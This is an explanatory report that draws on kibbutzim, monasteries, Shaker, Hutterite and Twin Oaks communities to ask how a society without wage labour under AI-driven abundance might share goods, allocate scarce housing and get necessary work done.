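# What kibbutzim, monasteries and communes show about governing a society without wage labour

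## The communities, and what abundance would change

An intentional community is a group of people who choose to live together under shared rules and for a shared purpose, and who pool some or all of their property. Christian monks have lived this way since late antiquity. The Hutterite colonies, various American communes and the Israeli kibbutzim came later. Most of these groups paid their members nothing for their work, yet somebody still had to decide who got the better house, who milked the cows and who could overrule whom. If machines did most of the work and people no longer made their living from wages, a whole society would likewise have to settle how to share goods, how to rank people and how to restrain whoever was in charge. No country has lived like that, so there is no direct evidence, but communities that did without wages on a small scale, some of them for centuries, are a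 reasonable place to start looking.

These communities were mostly poor or of middling wealth, and their members worked hard. Malaria laid up much of the workforce in the first kibbutzim, and the early Cistercians cleared their own fields. A few groups, such as the Harmony Society, did become rich. The record is therefore evidence about life without wages but not about life with plenty, so anyone who uses it to think about a rich, automated society has to work out separately what plenty would change.

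### Monks, communards and kibbutzniks

The kibbutz (plural kibbutzim) is a collective settlement in Israel. Young Zionist immigrants founded the first one, Degania, near the Sea of Galilee in 1910, and most of the others date from the 1930s and 1940s. Members owned almost nothing individually, ate in a common dining hall and lived by equal sharing, the rule that what a member consumes does not depend on what the member produces. Leviatan's *Lessons from the Kibbutz as a Real Utopia* gives a total kibbutz population of 85,000 in 1970 and 129,000 in 1991, before a decade of decline. From the late 1990s most kibbutzim replaced equal sharing with pay based on members' earnings, above a safety net, a change this report calls the pay reform. Kibbutzim that made this change are called renewing kibbutzim, and those that kept equal sharing are called communal kibbutzim.

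Benedictine monks and nuns follow the Rule that Benedict of Nursia wrote in Italy in the sixth century. They own nothing, divide the day between prayer, reading and manual work, and obey an abbot or abbess. A house might hold a dozen people or several hundred. The Cistercians began in 1098, when a group of monks left the abbey of Molesme for Cîteaux, in Burgundy, to keep Benedict's Rule more strictly. By the middle of the twelfth century they had more than 300 houses. The Cistercians required regular visitations, in which members of the order from other houses inspected a monastery.

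The Shakers, a Protestant sect, came from England to New York with their leader Ann Lee in 1774 and began to pool their property in 1787. At their height in the first half of the nineteenth century, several thousand of them lived in villages from Maine to Kentucky. Because they were celibate, they depended on converts and the orphans they took in for new members, and only one village, in Maine, survived into the twenty-first century.

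The preacher John Humphrey Noyes founded the Oneida Community in upstate New York in 1848. Its roughly 300 members held their goods in common and practised "complex marriage", under which every man was in principle the husband of every woman. They turned the community into a joint-stock company in 1881.

Two German pietist groups lasted longer. The followers of George Rapp left Württemberg for Pennsylvania and signed their property over to the Harmony Society in 1805. They took up celibacy soon afterwards, and their numbers fell from perhaps 800 to a handful by 1900. The Amana colonists settled seven villages in Iowa from 1855, grew to about 1,800 people and ended common ownership in 1932.

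The Hutterites are Anabaptists, Protestants who baptise only people old enough to ask for it. They adopted community of goods in Moravia in 1528, lost it and revived it more than once, and moved to the North American prairies in the 1870s. About 50,000 now live in several hundred colonies, and a colony usually splits in two when it reaches about 150 people. Twin Oaks, in rural Virginia, is the youngest of these communities, and its members share no common religion. Eight people started it in 1967, inspired by a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, and about a hundred people live there now.

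Celibate monks and the members of Oneida would have agreed on little, but their communities shared some practical problems. One was free riding, in which a member takes a share of what the group produces but contributes less than they could. Every community was also limited in what it could ask of its members by their exit options, meaning the lives they could have if they left. Another danger was leadership capture, in which leaders use common property or their office for their own benefit, or make themselves impossible to remove.

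### What would become cheap and what would stay scarce

Post-scarcity is a condition in which a society can supply most ordinary goods and services to everyone with little human work. Food, clothes, furniture, medicines, transport and house construction would become cheap, as would much of what clerks, drivers, programmers and tutors do. Land in places where people want to live would stay scarce, and so would social status, other people's attention and power over collective decisions. AI-driven abundance is the scenario in which AI and robots bring about post-scarcity, so that production no longer needs most people's labour.

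The British economist John Maynard Keynes had already set out this idea in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), as the Depression was taking hold. He supposed that capital might grow by 2 per cent a year and estimated that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent a year. From these figures he predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He thought that, without important wars or important population growth, humanity would by then have solved, or nearly solved, the "economic problem", his term for the struggle for subsistence. He suggested that a fifteen-hour week might be enough to satisfy people's remaining urge to work.

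Keynes did not think that everyone would then have enough of everything. He separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. Absolute needs can be met in full, but the wish for superiority may have no limit, because it rises with the general standard of living. He also looked to the rich for evidence of how people would live once they no longer had to earn, and their example depressed him. He thought most of them had failed at it, having "an independent income but no associations or duties or ties". Members of intentional communities are worth consulting too, if only because they are close to the reverse case, with no income of their own and more duties and ties than most people would accept.

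In his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch worked out in more detail what growth leaves scarce. He argued in the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership posts. He coined the term "positional goods" for such things, whose value depends on others having less of them. Other examples are the best house and the highest office.

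Hirsch used the term "positional good" more broadly and never defined it precisely. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs a definition from his examples, in which positional goods are scarce goods whose supply can hardly grow, at least not soon or without a loss of quality. Old Master paintings and fine landscapes are physically scarce. Status symbols lose their point when everyone has one. Other goods get worse with crowding, such as a little-known holiday spot that becomes too popular. Hirsch put leadership in this last group because he thought it was less enjoyable when shared.

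Hirsch contrasted this positional economy with a material economy, in which output per hour of labour can keep rising. He drew on Roy Harrod, an economist who in 1958 had distinguished "democratic wealth", which everyone could one day have, from "oligarchic wealth", which only a minority ever could. Automation would shift the boundary between the two. Harrod classed mansions and private parks as oligarchic partly because they take so much personal service to run. Robots could supply that service but not the parks themselves, at least near a city.

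Tyssedal also takes from Hirsch's book three ways people end up dividing a positional good. They may crowd in and spoil it. They may bid for it, so that the richest get it. Or the requirements for getting it may grow, as when candidates for the same few leading jobs need ever more years of education. A community with equal incomes rules out bidding, but the house with the view still has to go to somebody, whether by seniority, need, a lottery or a leader's favour.

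By late 2026, AI had changed paid work far less than this scenario supposes. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs figures showing that a quarter of US business establishments used AI and that companies had blamed it for 208,000 layoffs since May 2023. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a survey estimate that generative AI took up 6.3 per cent of US working hours in May. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) estimates that it saved 2.2 per cent of all hours in the first quarter, up from 1.6 per cent a year earlier.

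### From a finding to its condition

A finding about a commune depends on some fact about that community, called its condition here, and carries over to a world of abundance only if that condition does too. Checking this means identifying the condition and asking whether it would still hold if machines did most of the work.

Four conditions matter most: the communities needed their members' labour, members had chosen to belong, the groups were small enough for people to know one another, and a wider society bought their products, sent them recruits and took in those who left. Abundance removes the first almost by definition. It need not affect the other three, which a rich commune of a hundred volunteers could still have. A whole country could not have them, at least not in the same form, because most of its people would be there by birth and would never meet. So some findings stop applying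 because of abundance and others because of scale, and it is easy to confuse the two.

Bowes (1990), in *The Experiment That Did Not Fail*, describes a left-wing kibbutz she calls Goshen, where she did anthropological fieldwork in the mid-1970s. In early 1975 weeds threatened Goshen's cotton. Members opposed paid labour on principle, so they sent out foreign volunteers and then hoed the fields themselves, but the weeds kept spreading. When the general assembly, the kibbutz's governing body, met, those most against hiring stayed away, and those who cared most about the economy voted to take on workers the next day. A few days later, with the emergency over, the objectors attended another meeting, which reaffirmed Goshen's commitment to unpaid labour.

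Goshen had a firm rule against hired labour but broke it when it ran short of workers for its cotton. With a weeding robot it would not have needed them, so that finding would not hold under abundance. But the episode also shows members letting a principle bend without anyone having to renounce it. This depends on two principles being in conflict and, probably, on a group small enough for the objectors to guess how the vote would go without them. Abundance would change neither condition. It is less clear whether a nation of millions could do the same, though members of parliaments do abstain for similar reasons.

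### Survivors and volunteers

Communities that lasted left most of the records. A five-century-old abbey has charters, account rolls and visitation reports, while a commune that broke up in its second winter may have left only a few letters. Failed forerunners of the kibbutz are also easy to overlook, since Bowes gives only half a sentence to some short-lived experiments in communal living that came before Degania.

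Studying only the communities that survived risks mistaking their habits for the causes of their survival, an error usually called survivorship bias. Even if every community that lasted a century had made newcomers hand over their property, that would prove little without a count of how many communities that collapsed within five years had done the same. Leviatan, who taught at the University of Haifa, treats the kibbutz movement's hundred years as a sign that its principles sustained it, and writes that no other sizeable movement of utopian communities has survived as long. The Hutterites and the Benedictines have, so his claim holds only if religious groups are excluded. By his own account, only a quarter of kibbutzim still hold to those principles.

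Successful communities also attract sympathetic researchers. Bowes reports an argument by Toine van Teeffelen, a critic of anthropological work on Israel, that researchers who live on a kibbutz, under the constant scrutiny of its members, come to identify with it and find its bad sides hard to report. The kibbutz federations ran their own research institutes, and a member told Bowes in 1976 that "sociologists are the new ideologists of the kibbutz movement". Bowes does not wholly accept van Teeffelen's argument, but she takes it seriously and admits that her own thesis treated the kibbutz as more self-contained than it was. In *Where Community Happens*, Henry Near, a historian who joined Kibbutz Beit Ha'emek in 1955, deals mainly with the "classical" kibbutz before the changes of the 1980s. He explains that its significance, like that of Athenian democracy, shows most clearly in its period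 of glory. That choice is fair for a historian of ideas, but in a study of what makes communities last, it would amount to picking the sample by its outcome.

Members also chose to join, so they are not representative of people in general. Bowes writes that the first communal settlers in Palestine were mostly male and in their late teens and early twenties; all were Zionists, and many came from Jewish scout groups in Europe. Near thinks people join and stay partly because of a "collective experience", an almost mystical sense of oneness that a group can feel after a night of dancing or talk, and he notes that it typically happens to the young. People who have felt it may be glad to share a dining hall for life, but that is poor evidence of how a fifty-year-old who likes to eat alone would take to the same arrangement.

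The kibbutzim could have tried their system on people who had not chosen it after 1948, when many Jewish immigrants reached Israel from North Africa and Arabia. According to Bowes, the kibbutz movement considered these immigrants quite unsuitable because they lacked socialist ideas and did not want to live in the countryside. The authorities instead sent those bound for rural areas to moshavim, which were cooperative villages made up of family farms.

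Children born into a community did not choose it, so studying them partly addresses the problem of self-selection. Leviatan cites a study from the late 1960s of about 600 kibbutz founders and 900 second-generation members. About 90 per cent or more of the founders were highly committed to kibbutz life, compared with 70 to 80 per cent of the younger group. The drop is modest, which counts against the view that only volunteers can live this way. But the younger group had an average age of 27 and included only members, so the study probably missed people who had already left.

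### Is the kibbutz a laboratory?

Bowes has a more basic objection, to sociologists' habit of using the kibbutz in particular as a laboratory for testing theories about families, work or old age under roughly controlled conditions. Her fullest example is a 1984 paper by Leviatan. He held that researchers could study one aspect of kibbutz life apart from the rest, that small size need not rule out comparison with large societies, and that a sample of other Israelis could control for whatever in the results was due to Israel rather than the kibbutz.

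Bowes concludes that part of the kibbutzim's success came from outside the communities themselves. They got access to land through the Jewish National Fund, the Zionist movement's land agency, and recruits through youth movements in Europe that prepared young people for settlement. After independence, an official settlement department gradually replaced their expensive short-term debts with long-term, low-interest loans. Kibbutz members also helped to run the state that set these terms. They held four of the eighteen cabinet seats in the Labor government of 1974 to 1977, although the movement had only a few per cent of the population.

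Bowes's most telling example is the position of women. Kibbutz women in the early years tried to free themselves from domestic chores, but by the 1970s women at Goshen worked mainly in services and childcare. Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher, in a 1975 book on women in the kibbutz, had attributed the pattern to biology, whereas Bowes attributes it to politics. The mostly male movement put statehood first and never made women's roles a priority. Labor governments that included kibbutz members conceded laws on marriage and women's work to the religious parties to get their way on matters they thought more important. If she is right, the kibbutz was not a clean experiment on human nature, because the position of women there resulted at least partly from Israeli coalition bargaining.

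She thinks it would be a sterile overreaction to say that the kibbutz can't be compared with anything else, and that researchers should include the environment in their analysis. This is sound advice for the other communities too, since the Shakers sold seeds and furniture to their neighbours and medieval abbeys lived on land that nobles gave them.

The openness of the kibbutz makes it a bad laboratory, but it also makes members' decisions to stay or leave unusually informative. People in a closed community may put up with its order because they have never seen another, in which case their staying reveals little. Kibbutz members served in the military with other Israelis from the age of eighteen, many worked outside the kibbutz, especially from the 1980s, and they could move to a town whenever they liked. Leviatan's ideal utopian community is one whose members join freely, know what other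 lives are open to them and may leave at will, and he thinks the kibbutzim came close to it until the late 1980s. Members' choices are therefore some evidence of how equal sharing compared with an alternative they knew, and much better evidence than the choices of a medieval monk whose parents gave him to the abbey as a child. Members had no savings to take with them, which made leaving less attractive, but they still knew what life outside was like.

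## Sharing goods without prices or wages

A kibbutz gave its members meals, shirts, electricity and a room instead of wages, so somebody had to decide how many shirts and which room each member got. In most societies, a person who badly wants a second coat buys it and goes without something else. A community without prices has to judge which wants count as needs. Benedict left that judgment to the abbot, while the kibbutzim left it to committees and a vote.

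### The abbot's list

In chapter 33 of his Rule, Benedict forbade monks to own anything, even a book or a pen, or to give or accept anything without the abbot's permission. In chapter 34, he wanted common goods divided according to need rather than equally. He took this principle from the first Christians in the Acts of the Apostles, and he understood need as weakness. A monk who could manage with less was to thank God, and one who needed more was to feel humbled. Monks stood in choir by date of entry, but seniority did not entitle them to better clothing.

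Benedict decided most questions of need in advance by listing what each monk should receive. In chapter 55 of his Rule, he allowed each monk two tunics and two cowls (hooded robes), so that he had something to wear at night and on washing day, along with a work garment, stockings and shoes. A monk who received new clothes returned the old ones at once, for the poor. A monk going on a journey took underwear and a slightly better cowl from the wardrobe and returned them when he got home. Benedict also set a daily allowance of a pound of bread, two cooked dishes in case someone could not eat one of them, and a modest amount of wine, though he set the amount of wine with some misgiving because people differ. The abbot could add to these allowances after heavy work, and the very weak got meat.

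The cellarer, the monk in charge of the stores, handed out food and acted only on the abbot's orders. If a monk asked him for something unreasonable, he had to refuse humbly and give his reason (chapter 31). The monk could presumably appeal to the abbot, but the cellarer was already following the abbot's orders, and Benedict prescribed severe discipline for grumbling, or "murmuring".

Benedict seems to have expected some monks to cheat. He told the abbot to search their beds for private property, and to issue everyone with a knife, a pen, a needle and a handkerchief so that nobody could use need as an excuse. The abbot was the greater risk, because an old monk could not easily complain if the abbot had favourites or simply failed to notice that the monk was cold. Benedict's Rule is a set of orders, so it is poor evidence of what monks did. Philip Lawrence, writing as abbot of Christ in the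 Desert, a monastery in New Mexico, warns in a commentary on chapter 33 against paying monks salaries or giving them spending money that they need not account for, which suggests that some monasteries did so.

### From the common shirt to the personal budget

The first kibbutzim went further than Benedict. A communal storehouse washed the clothes and handed them back out by size (small, medium or large), so a member might wear a different shirt each week. In the 1930s and 1940s, after long arguments, kibbutzim began to mark each garment with its wearer's number. Some members objected that this violated the principle of common property.

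By the 1950s, kibbutzim supplied clothes in two ways. Under the first, which members called the norm, a clothing committee listed what each person should receive within a set period, and the storehouse keeper issued it. This was close to Benedict's list, except that members could change it by voting. Men were mostly content with the norm, but women wanted more choice in what they wore on the Sabbath. Under the second, every member received the same personal allowance to spend on whatever clothes they liked. The storehouse supplied work clothes separately, whenever someone needed them.

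Opponents of the allowance expected visible differences in dress and worried about members who had never handled a budget. Supporters replied that members were equal if they received the same allowance, whatever they bought with it, and that members who could not get what they wanted inside the kibbutz would look for it outside. The supporters won in the long run, as kibbutzim that adopted the allowance did not go back to the norm and gradually added other goods to the allowance.

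The disputes were often about the word "need", since the kibbutz owed its members what they needed but not what they merely wanted. In 1954 a woman at Afikim, one of the richest kibbutzim, recalled in its bulletin that members had once almost voted another woman out for owning a private pair of stockings. By then members of other kibbutzim were asking for the clothing budget to include nylon stockings as a need. Formally, the committees put their proposals to the general assembly, which met every week in the classic kibbutz, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Kibbutz Movement*. So a member who lost an argument with the storehouse keeper could take it to the assembly, while a monk had hardly any way to appeal. But it was hard to complain about clothing in front of several hundred neighbours, and many complaints probably got no further than the storehouse, where members called the keepers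 harsh and the keepers called them demanding.

Gifts caused more trouble, because a dress from an aunt in Tel Aviv gave a member more than the norm allowed, however carefully the committee had set it. Some kibbutzim made members report such gifts and deducted them from the clothes the storehouse owed each member, which equalised the number of dresses but not necessarily their quality. Benedict had been stricter, and let the abbot give a monk's present to someone else.

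An allowance for clothes could still only be spent on clothes, whereas a single personal budget let members spend less on clothes and more on travel without a committee's approval. A single budget handles differences in taste much better than differences in need, since a child's serious illness may cost more than any equal budget would cover. Kibbutzim therefore kept medical care and schooling out of the personal budget for a long time and left unusual cases to committees. At Degania, members' salaries went into a common account until the pay reform. In return, members received free services and an allowance that usually depended on family size, as the Sunday Observer's *Israel's oldest kibbutz votes for privatisation* (2007) reported.

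Committees could also narrow what counted as a special need when money was short. According to Israel National News, 67 per cent of kibbutzim paid for alternative medicine in 2000, but only 12 per cent did in 2004. Gila Adar, a former head of the University of Haifa's kibbutz institute, said that most kibbutzim tended to cover what the state's health insurance law covered and leave the rest to members' own budgets. Many were going through the pay reform in those years, so the drop doesn't show how a settled, equal-sharing community defines illness. But Adar's account suggests that a community can settle arguments over which needs to cover by borrowing a list that a larger society has already debated.

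### Why members overuse a free good

Suppose 100 households share one electricity bill equally, and a kilowatt-hour costs 55 agorot (100 agorot make one Israeli shekel). Each household values its first kilowatt-hour of the day at 190 agorot, because it keeps the fridge and a lamp running, and each further one at 10 agorot less than the one before. The fourteenth is then worth 60 agorot, the fifteenth 50 and the twentieth nothing. A household billed by its own meter stops at fourteen, since the fifteenth would cost more than it is worth. Under the shared bill, it pays only a hundredth of the cost of each extra kilowatt-hour it uses, about half an agora, so it uses nineteen.

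Those five extra kilowatt-hours are worth 150 agorot to the household but cost 275. Since all the households do the same, each pays the full 275 through its share of the bill and is 125 agorot a day worse off than if everyone had stopped at fourteen. A household that cuts back alone gives up 150 agorot's worth of comfort and saves less than 3 agorot on its bill. More generally, if *n* households split the bill and a unit costs *c*, each goes on using electricity until the last unit is worth only *c/n* to it, when it ought to stop at *c*. Each household therefore has less reason to save electricity as the group grows.

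Meters can reduce this waste without making incomes unequal. *The kibbutz under pressure* (Tramer, 1992) describes a kibbutz in the Jordan Valley that had previously relied on moral appeals alone to persuade people to save power. It worked out the average use for households of each size, gave every household the value of that amount and then charged for what it used, so that a frugal household kept the difference. Consumption fell by 30 per cent in a year, compared with 26 per cent in the example above, where it fell from nineteen kilowatt-hours to fourteen. One couple told Tramer that they now felt freer to use electricity because they would be paying for any extra, yet they used less than their allowance. They had realised that other people had wasted far more than they themselves had saved by being careful.

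This was a single kibbutz with no comparison group, and a mild winter might explain part of the fall. But Tramer disliked most of the market-minded changes the kibbutzim were then discussing, so she had no obvious motive to exaggerate the success of this one. *Consequences of a Price Incentive on Free Riding and Electric Energy Consumption* (Elinder, Escobar and Petré, 2017) provides better evidence, from apartment households that began to be billed individually for electricity. The households cut back as soon as they heard that they would have to pay, and almost all of the reduction came from those that had been using very large amounts. That fits the couple's complaint. But some heavy users may leave the heating on with the windows open, while others are old and always cold. An allowance that depends only on household size treats them alike, so even a kibbutz with meters needs someone to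 consider special cases.

Waste can also be low without prices, provided that people can see one another. Avieli did fieldwork in three kibbutzim between 2006 and 2009 and, in *The collective and the individual in contemporary kibbutz dining rooms* (2012), reconstructs how members used to eat. They filled the tables in order of arrival, and the food came only when all eight seats were taken. If someone took too much from the common bowls, seven other hungry people saw it. A former dining-hall manager told Avieli that members would joke about it, though "it wasn't really joking". The arrangement left little food to throw away, although it was not very fair in the poor early years, when fast eaters got more than slow ones.

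The kibbutzim then switched to self-service. Diners could now choose their food and their company, and they loaded their plates and threw away what they could not finish. Dog owners put out boxes for the leftover meat. At Tipa, the only one of the three kibbutzim that still served free meals, members took so much food home that the catering manager locked the refrigerators. Many other kibbutzim started to charge for meals, and Avieli passes on a movement official's report that dining halls that charged produced 75 per cent less garbage. The figure is rough at best, but it is easy to believe that waste fell.

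Charging for meals also had drawbacks. Demand fell in the two dining halls that charged, and both stopped serving weekday dinners, although outside caterers later brought some evening meals back to one of them. One member at Kibbutz Mishmar thought that charging had revived a hall where only the elderly still ate, while another said he felt as if he had lost a limb.

### What the sharing kibbutzim now charge for

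Most of the kibbutzim that still share equally have stopped supplying at least some goods for free. *Communal and Interwoven Kibbutzim*, a survey by Shlomo Getz and Hanna Goldemberg of the University of Haifa, counted 33 of these kibbutzim at the end of 2025, about an eighth of all kibbutzim. Seven of the 33 are "interwoven", where veteran members continue to share while new members live under the rules of a renewing kibbutz. The table compares the latest figures with those from the survey for the end of 2024.

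| | End of 2024 (34 kibbutzim) | End of 2025 (33 kibbutzim) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for electricity | 20 (about 60%) | 19 (about 60%) |
| Charge for dining-hall meals | 20 (60%) | 21 (64%) |
| Charge for water | 5 (15%) | 7 (21%) |
| Allow private cars | 23 (68%) | 25 (75%) |

With so few kibbutzim, a change of one or two means little, and Getz and Goldemberg think that little has changed overall in five years. Members of these kibbutzim still share equally, though most of them pay for their lunch.

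Charging is more common in kibbutzim where members are discussing a change of system. All of these kibbutzim allow private cars, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Among those that were debating a change or had already decided on one, all but one charge for food and two thirds charge for electricity. Among the rest, a third charge for food and a third for electricity.

Some kibbutz members would read this as proof of a slippery slope. One woman at Mishmar told Avieli that her father had fought self-service because he thought a kettle at home today would mean a gas stove tomorrow and no dining hall by next week. He may have been right, since people who get used to paying for meals may start to ask why their pay should not reflect their work. It is equally possible that members who have already lost faith in equal sharing vote for both charging and pay reform, or that debt pushes a kibbutz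 towards both. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also leaves out kibbutzim that have completed the pay reform, so it cannot show how often charging was followed by reform. Finding that out would require following kibbutzim from before they first charged for anything. About a third of the kibbutzim where nobody is discussing a new system charge for food or electricity, so charging and equal sharing can coexist at least for a time.

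### Cheap electricity and the house with the view

Overuse is a problem because the wasted good costs something to make. If a kilowatt-hour in the example cost 5 agorot instead of 55, a household with its own meter would also use nineteen, since the nineteenth is worth 10 agorot to it. The common bill would then cause no waste, and installing meters would be pointless. Under AI-driven abundance, the same would be true of bread, shirts and most of what the storehouse keepers used to argue over.

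The example assumes that people's wants are limited, since the twentieth kilowatt-hour is worth nothing to anybody. That is reasonable for soup, but less so for electricity if a household can use any amount of it to run machines, so a community would probably still want to meter or cap electricity. Meters also work among strangers, whereas the seven other people at the table could restrain a greedy diner only because they would meet him again at supper.

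Cheap production does not make positional goods, such as the best-placed house, less scarce. The communities shared out scarce goods in several ways, but nobody seems to have compared these systematically, so any judgement has to be rough.

Kibbutzim used a queue to share cars. The Los Angeles Times' *Capitalism on the Kibbutz* describes members signing up for vehicles that the kibbutz owned. A queue works fairly well for something returned the same evening, because whoever misses out today can use it tomorrow, but it works badly when someone needs a car without warning. Many members evidently found it inconvenient, since three quarters of the sharing kibbutzim now let members have their own cars. However, cars are among the goods that robots could make plentiful.

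A house is occupied for years, so it can't be shared like goods that are returned the same evening. Kibbutzim generally allocated housing by seniority, often with points for age and years of membership, so veterans moved into the new flats and younger members took the ones they left. The rule's great advantage is that it leaves little to argue about, and members who wait eventually become veterans. But it gives the most space to people whose children have grown up and the least to young families, and members get better housing only if the kibbutz keeps building or people leave. In a whole country, where nearly everyone becomes a member at birth, seniority would simply mean age. Benedict rejected ranking by age even for places in choir, where a boy who had entered the monastery early stood ahead of an older man who entered after him.

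Some Hutterites have used a lottery to decide where members would live. When a colony was about to divide, its members formed two groups of families, everyone packed, and then they drew lots to decide which group would leave for the new site. Since nobody knew beforehand whether their own group would leave, everyone had a reason to make the two groups equal. A lottery works even among strangers, so it would suit a large society better than most of these rules. However, it takes no account of need, so a person in a wheelchair may draw a third-floor flat.

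A committee is worth keeping because it can consider exceptional needs, such as a wheelchair. But its members have friends and enemies, and they have to know a good deal about the applicants to judge them fairly. It is probably sensible to use a mechanical rule for most people and a committee for exceptions, which is roughly what the kibbutzim did.

Kibbutzim have been slower to abandon collectively owned housing than free meals or shared cars. Getz and Goldemberg found that one interwoven kibbutz had transferred flats to their occupants as private property, three more had decided to and another was discussing it, while none of the 26 fully communal kibbutzim had it on the agenda. This is some evidence that people can live for decades with housing that nobody buys, but it is weaker than it looks, because a kibbutz that hands over its flats usually adopts the pay reform soon afterwards and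 is then no longer counted.

Communities that give members equal personal budgets could also let them bid for scarce goods. If everyone has the same income, the house with the view goes to whoever will give up the most for it, and no one can outbid the others by being richer. This might have worked quite well in a kibbutz of the 1990s, since a bidder would have had to forgo holidays or a better kitchen. Under abundance those things cost next to nothing, so bidders would have little to give up. People who want the same house would all bid nearly everything they have, and the community would be back to drawing lots among them. Bidding would help only to the extent that people want different scarce things, for example if one wants the view and another wants the flat above the café.

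## Getting necessary work done without pay

Equal sharing gives members little financial incentive to work more, since a member who works another hour keeps almost none of the result. If *N* members share everything equally and one of them produces extra output worth *y*, that member gets back only *y/N*. The average kibbutz had about 440 members, so someone who picked an extra 100 shekels' worth of oranges got back about 0.23 shekels.

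Suppose the picking takes an hour, and the member would give up an hour's rest for 40 shekels but not for less. Someone who sold their own oranges would do the picking, but a kibbutz member who cared only about their own share would not. If all 440 members skip the picking, each gains rest worth 40 shekels but loses 100 shekels of income, leaving each 60 shekels worse off.

Members may have other reasons to get up, since they may care about the rest of the kibbutz or dread what people will say. Let *a* be the value that a member puts on a shekel going to somebody else, compared with one of their own. Let *s* be what a reputation for laziness would cost them, and *c* the value of the hour's rest. The member then works if

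*y/N* + *a* × *y*(*N* − 1)/*N* + *s* > *c*

A member with no concern for others will pick oranges only if avoiding disapproval is worth almost 40 shekels an hour to them, and disapproval only works if somebody notices who isn't working. For a member who doesn't mind disapproval, *a* has to be about 0.4, which is a high level of concern for 439 neighbours. In a larger group, *y/N* shrinks towards zero, but the altruism term hardly changes, because whatever the member doesn't keep goes to the others. Altruism could therefore get people to work even in a country of millions, provided they cared as much about strangers as kibbutz members did about one another.

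*Productivity of a Commune* (Cosgel and Murray, 1997) discusses a further possibility, that members adjust their effort to what they see others doing. A member whose laziness spreads would lose more than 0.23 shekels, but in this example 176 people would have to stay in bed before that member's own loss reached 40 shekels.

### Hours and effort on the kibbutz

In Israel's censuses of 1961, 1972, 1983 and 1995, when all kibbutzim still shared equally, kibbutz members reported working longer weekly hours than Jews in the cities and in other rural areas. The comparison covers people aged 25 to 64 who did at least some work. It probably understates the difference, because it leaves out people without a job, and nearly everyone on a kibbutz worked.

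Part of the difference may come from what counted as work. Cooking for the dining hall and minding other people's children were jobs on a kibbutz, but a census would not normally count the hours a woman in Haifa spent cooking and minding her own children. The averages are also rough because they come from broad bands, such as 15 to 34 hours a week. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with large numbers of members staying away from work.

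Hours are a poor measure of how hard or how well people worked. In a 2005 survey, kibbutz members rated their own kibbutz's work ethic from 1 to 4. Many kibbutzim had adopted the pay reform by then, so the ratings can be compared across different degrees of sharing. Members gave lower ratings where sharing was more equal, even among kibbutzim of similar wealth, though the ratings may not have fallen steadily with each step towards equality. Members of the more equal kibbutzim gave higher ratings to the social atmosphere and cultural activities, however.

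The survey measured opinions of other people's work rather than the work itself. Members who share income equally lose some of it when a neighbour is idle, so they have more reason to notice idleness, while those who voted for the pay reform may have wanted to believe that it had worked. Earlier case studies found kibbutz members more motivated at work than other Israelis. Equal sharing probably reduced effort somewhat, but much less than the formula would predict for people who thought only of their own share.

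### Who noticed, and what they could see

A veteran of Degania recalled that when one member shirked, nobody said anything to him, but the mood around him in the dining hall that evening was so bad that he left the next morning.

Kibbutzim relied on disapproval to discourage shirking, although the work organiser, who assigned people to jobs, could also give a shirker a worse one. They rarely expelled anyone, partly because expelling a lazy man would have meant expelling his wife and children too. Expulsion would also have weakened one of the main attractions of equal sharing, its protection against illness and bad luck, because sick members could never be sure that others wouldn't mistake their weakness for laziness.

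Disapproval worked only if other people saw the shirking. Much kibbutz work, such as milking or kitchen work, was easy to watch, and orange pickers could count the bags the person beside them had filled. News of the shirking also had to spread, which it did quickly among people who worked together, lived next door and sent their children to the same schools. And the shirker had to mind the disapproval, as most people would if they ate supper every night with those who disapproved.

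All this depends on groups being small. Kibbutzim ranged from under a hundred members to just over a thousand, and the smaller ones were no more likely to keep equal sharing. Gossip therefore seems to work about as well among a thousand people as among a hundred. The kibbutzim provide no evidence about larger groups, since the early proposal to merge them all into one was never carried out.

Neighbours are much better at checking attendance than quality. Anyone can see that someone is missing from the orchard at six in the morning. It is harder to see whether a teacher has prepared the lesson or an engineer has thought properly about a pump, and most neighbours would not know enough to judge. This may explain why members worked long hours yet complained about the work ethic. It also suggests that the problem grew as kibbutzim moved from farming into industry, which made up roughly 80 per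 cent of their production by about 2010.

### Labour credits at Twin Oaks

Twin Oaks keeps a formal account of hours, and each member owes the community a weekly quota of labour credits. The founders took this idea from Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, in which unpleasant jobs earn more credits. In the novel, an hour of cleaning sewers earns one and a half credits, while an hour in the flower garden earns a tenth of a credit.

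GEO's *Working on the Good Life at Twin Oaks Community*, a member's account from 2001, describes how the early members tried varying the credits earned for different jobs. At first they set the rates as a group, and argued about whose job was the hardest. Then they let each member rate jobs by personal taste, so two people canning tomatoes together could earn different credits for the same work. Personal rates steer each job towards whoever minds it least, but they also reward people for exaggerating their dislikes. Members thought both versions unfair. By the mid-1970s they had settled on the rule that an hour of anyone's work at any job earns one credit. Childcare was an exception, and earned only part of a credit, depending on the child's age. A child needs care twenty-four hours a day, and at full credit the community could have supported only one or two children.

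Giving every job equal credit doesn't settle who does the unpleasant ones. Kat Kinkade, a founder of Twin Oaks, thought Skinner had overlooked how much tastes differ, since each job appeals to some people but not to everyone. Some members would rather rake sludge at the sewage plant than sit through a three-hour meeting. Everyone takes a turn at washing dishes. If nobody wants a job, the community finds another way to do it or leaves it undone. This approach is reasonable for raking sludge but would be a poor way to staff a hospital night shift.

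Twin Oaks had a work quota of 45.5 hours a week in 2001. C.A.L.L. (2007), a newsletter about communes, reported a quota of 44 hours, and a later issue, C.A.L.L. (2013), reported 42. Twin Oaks now puts it at 38.5. The quota is higher than it would be if it covered only the work counted in an ordinary job, because it includes cooking, cleaning, laundry, childcare and mowing the lawn. Less than half of the work earns money. Members also get credit when they are ill, and those who work more than the quota save the extra hours for holidays.

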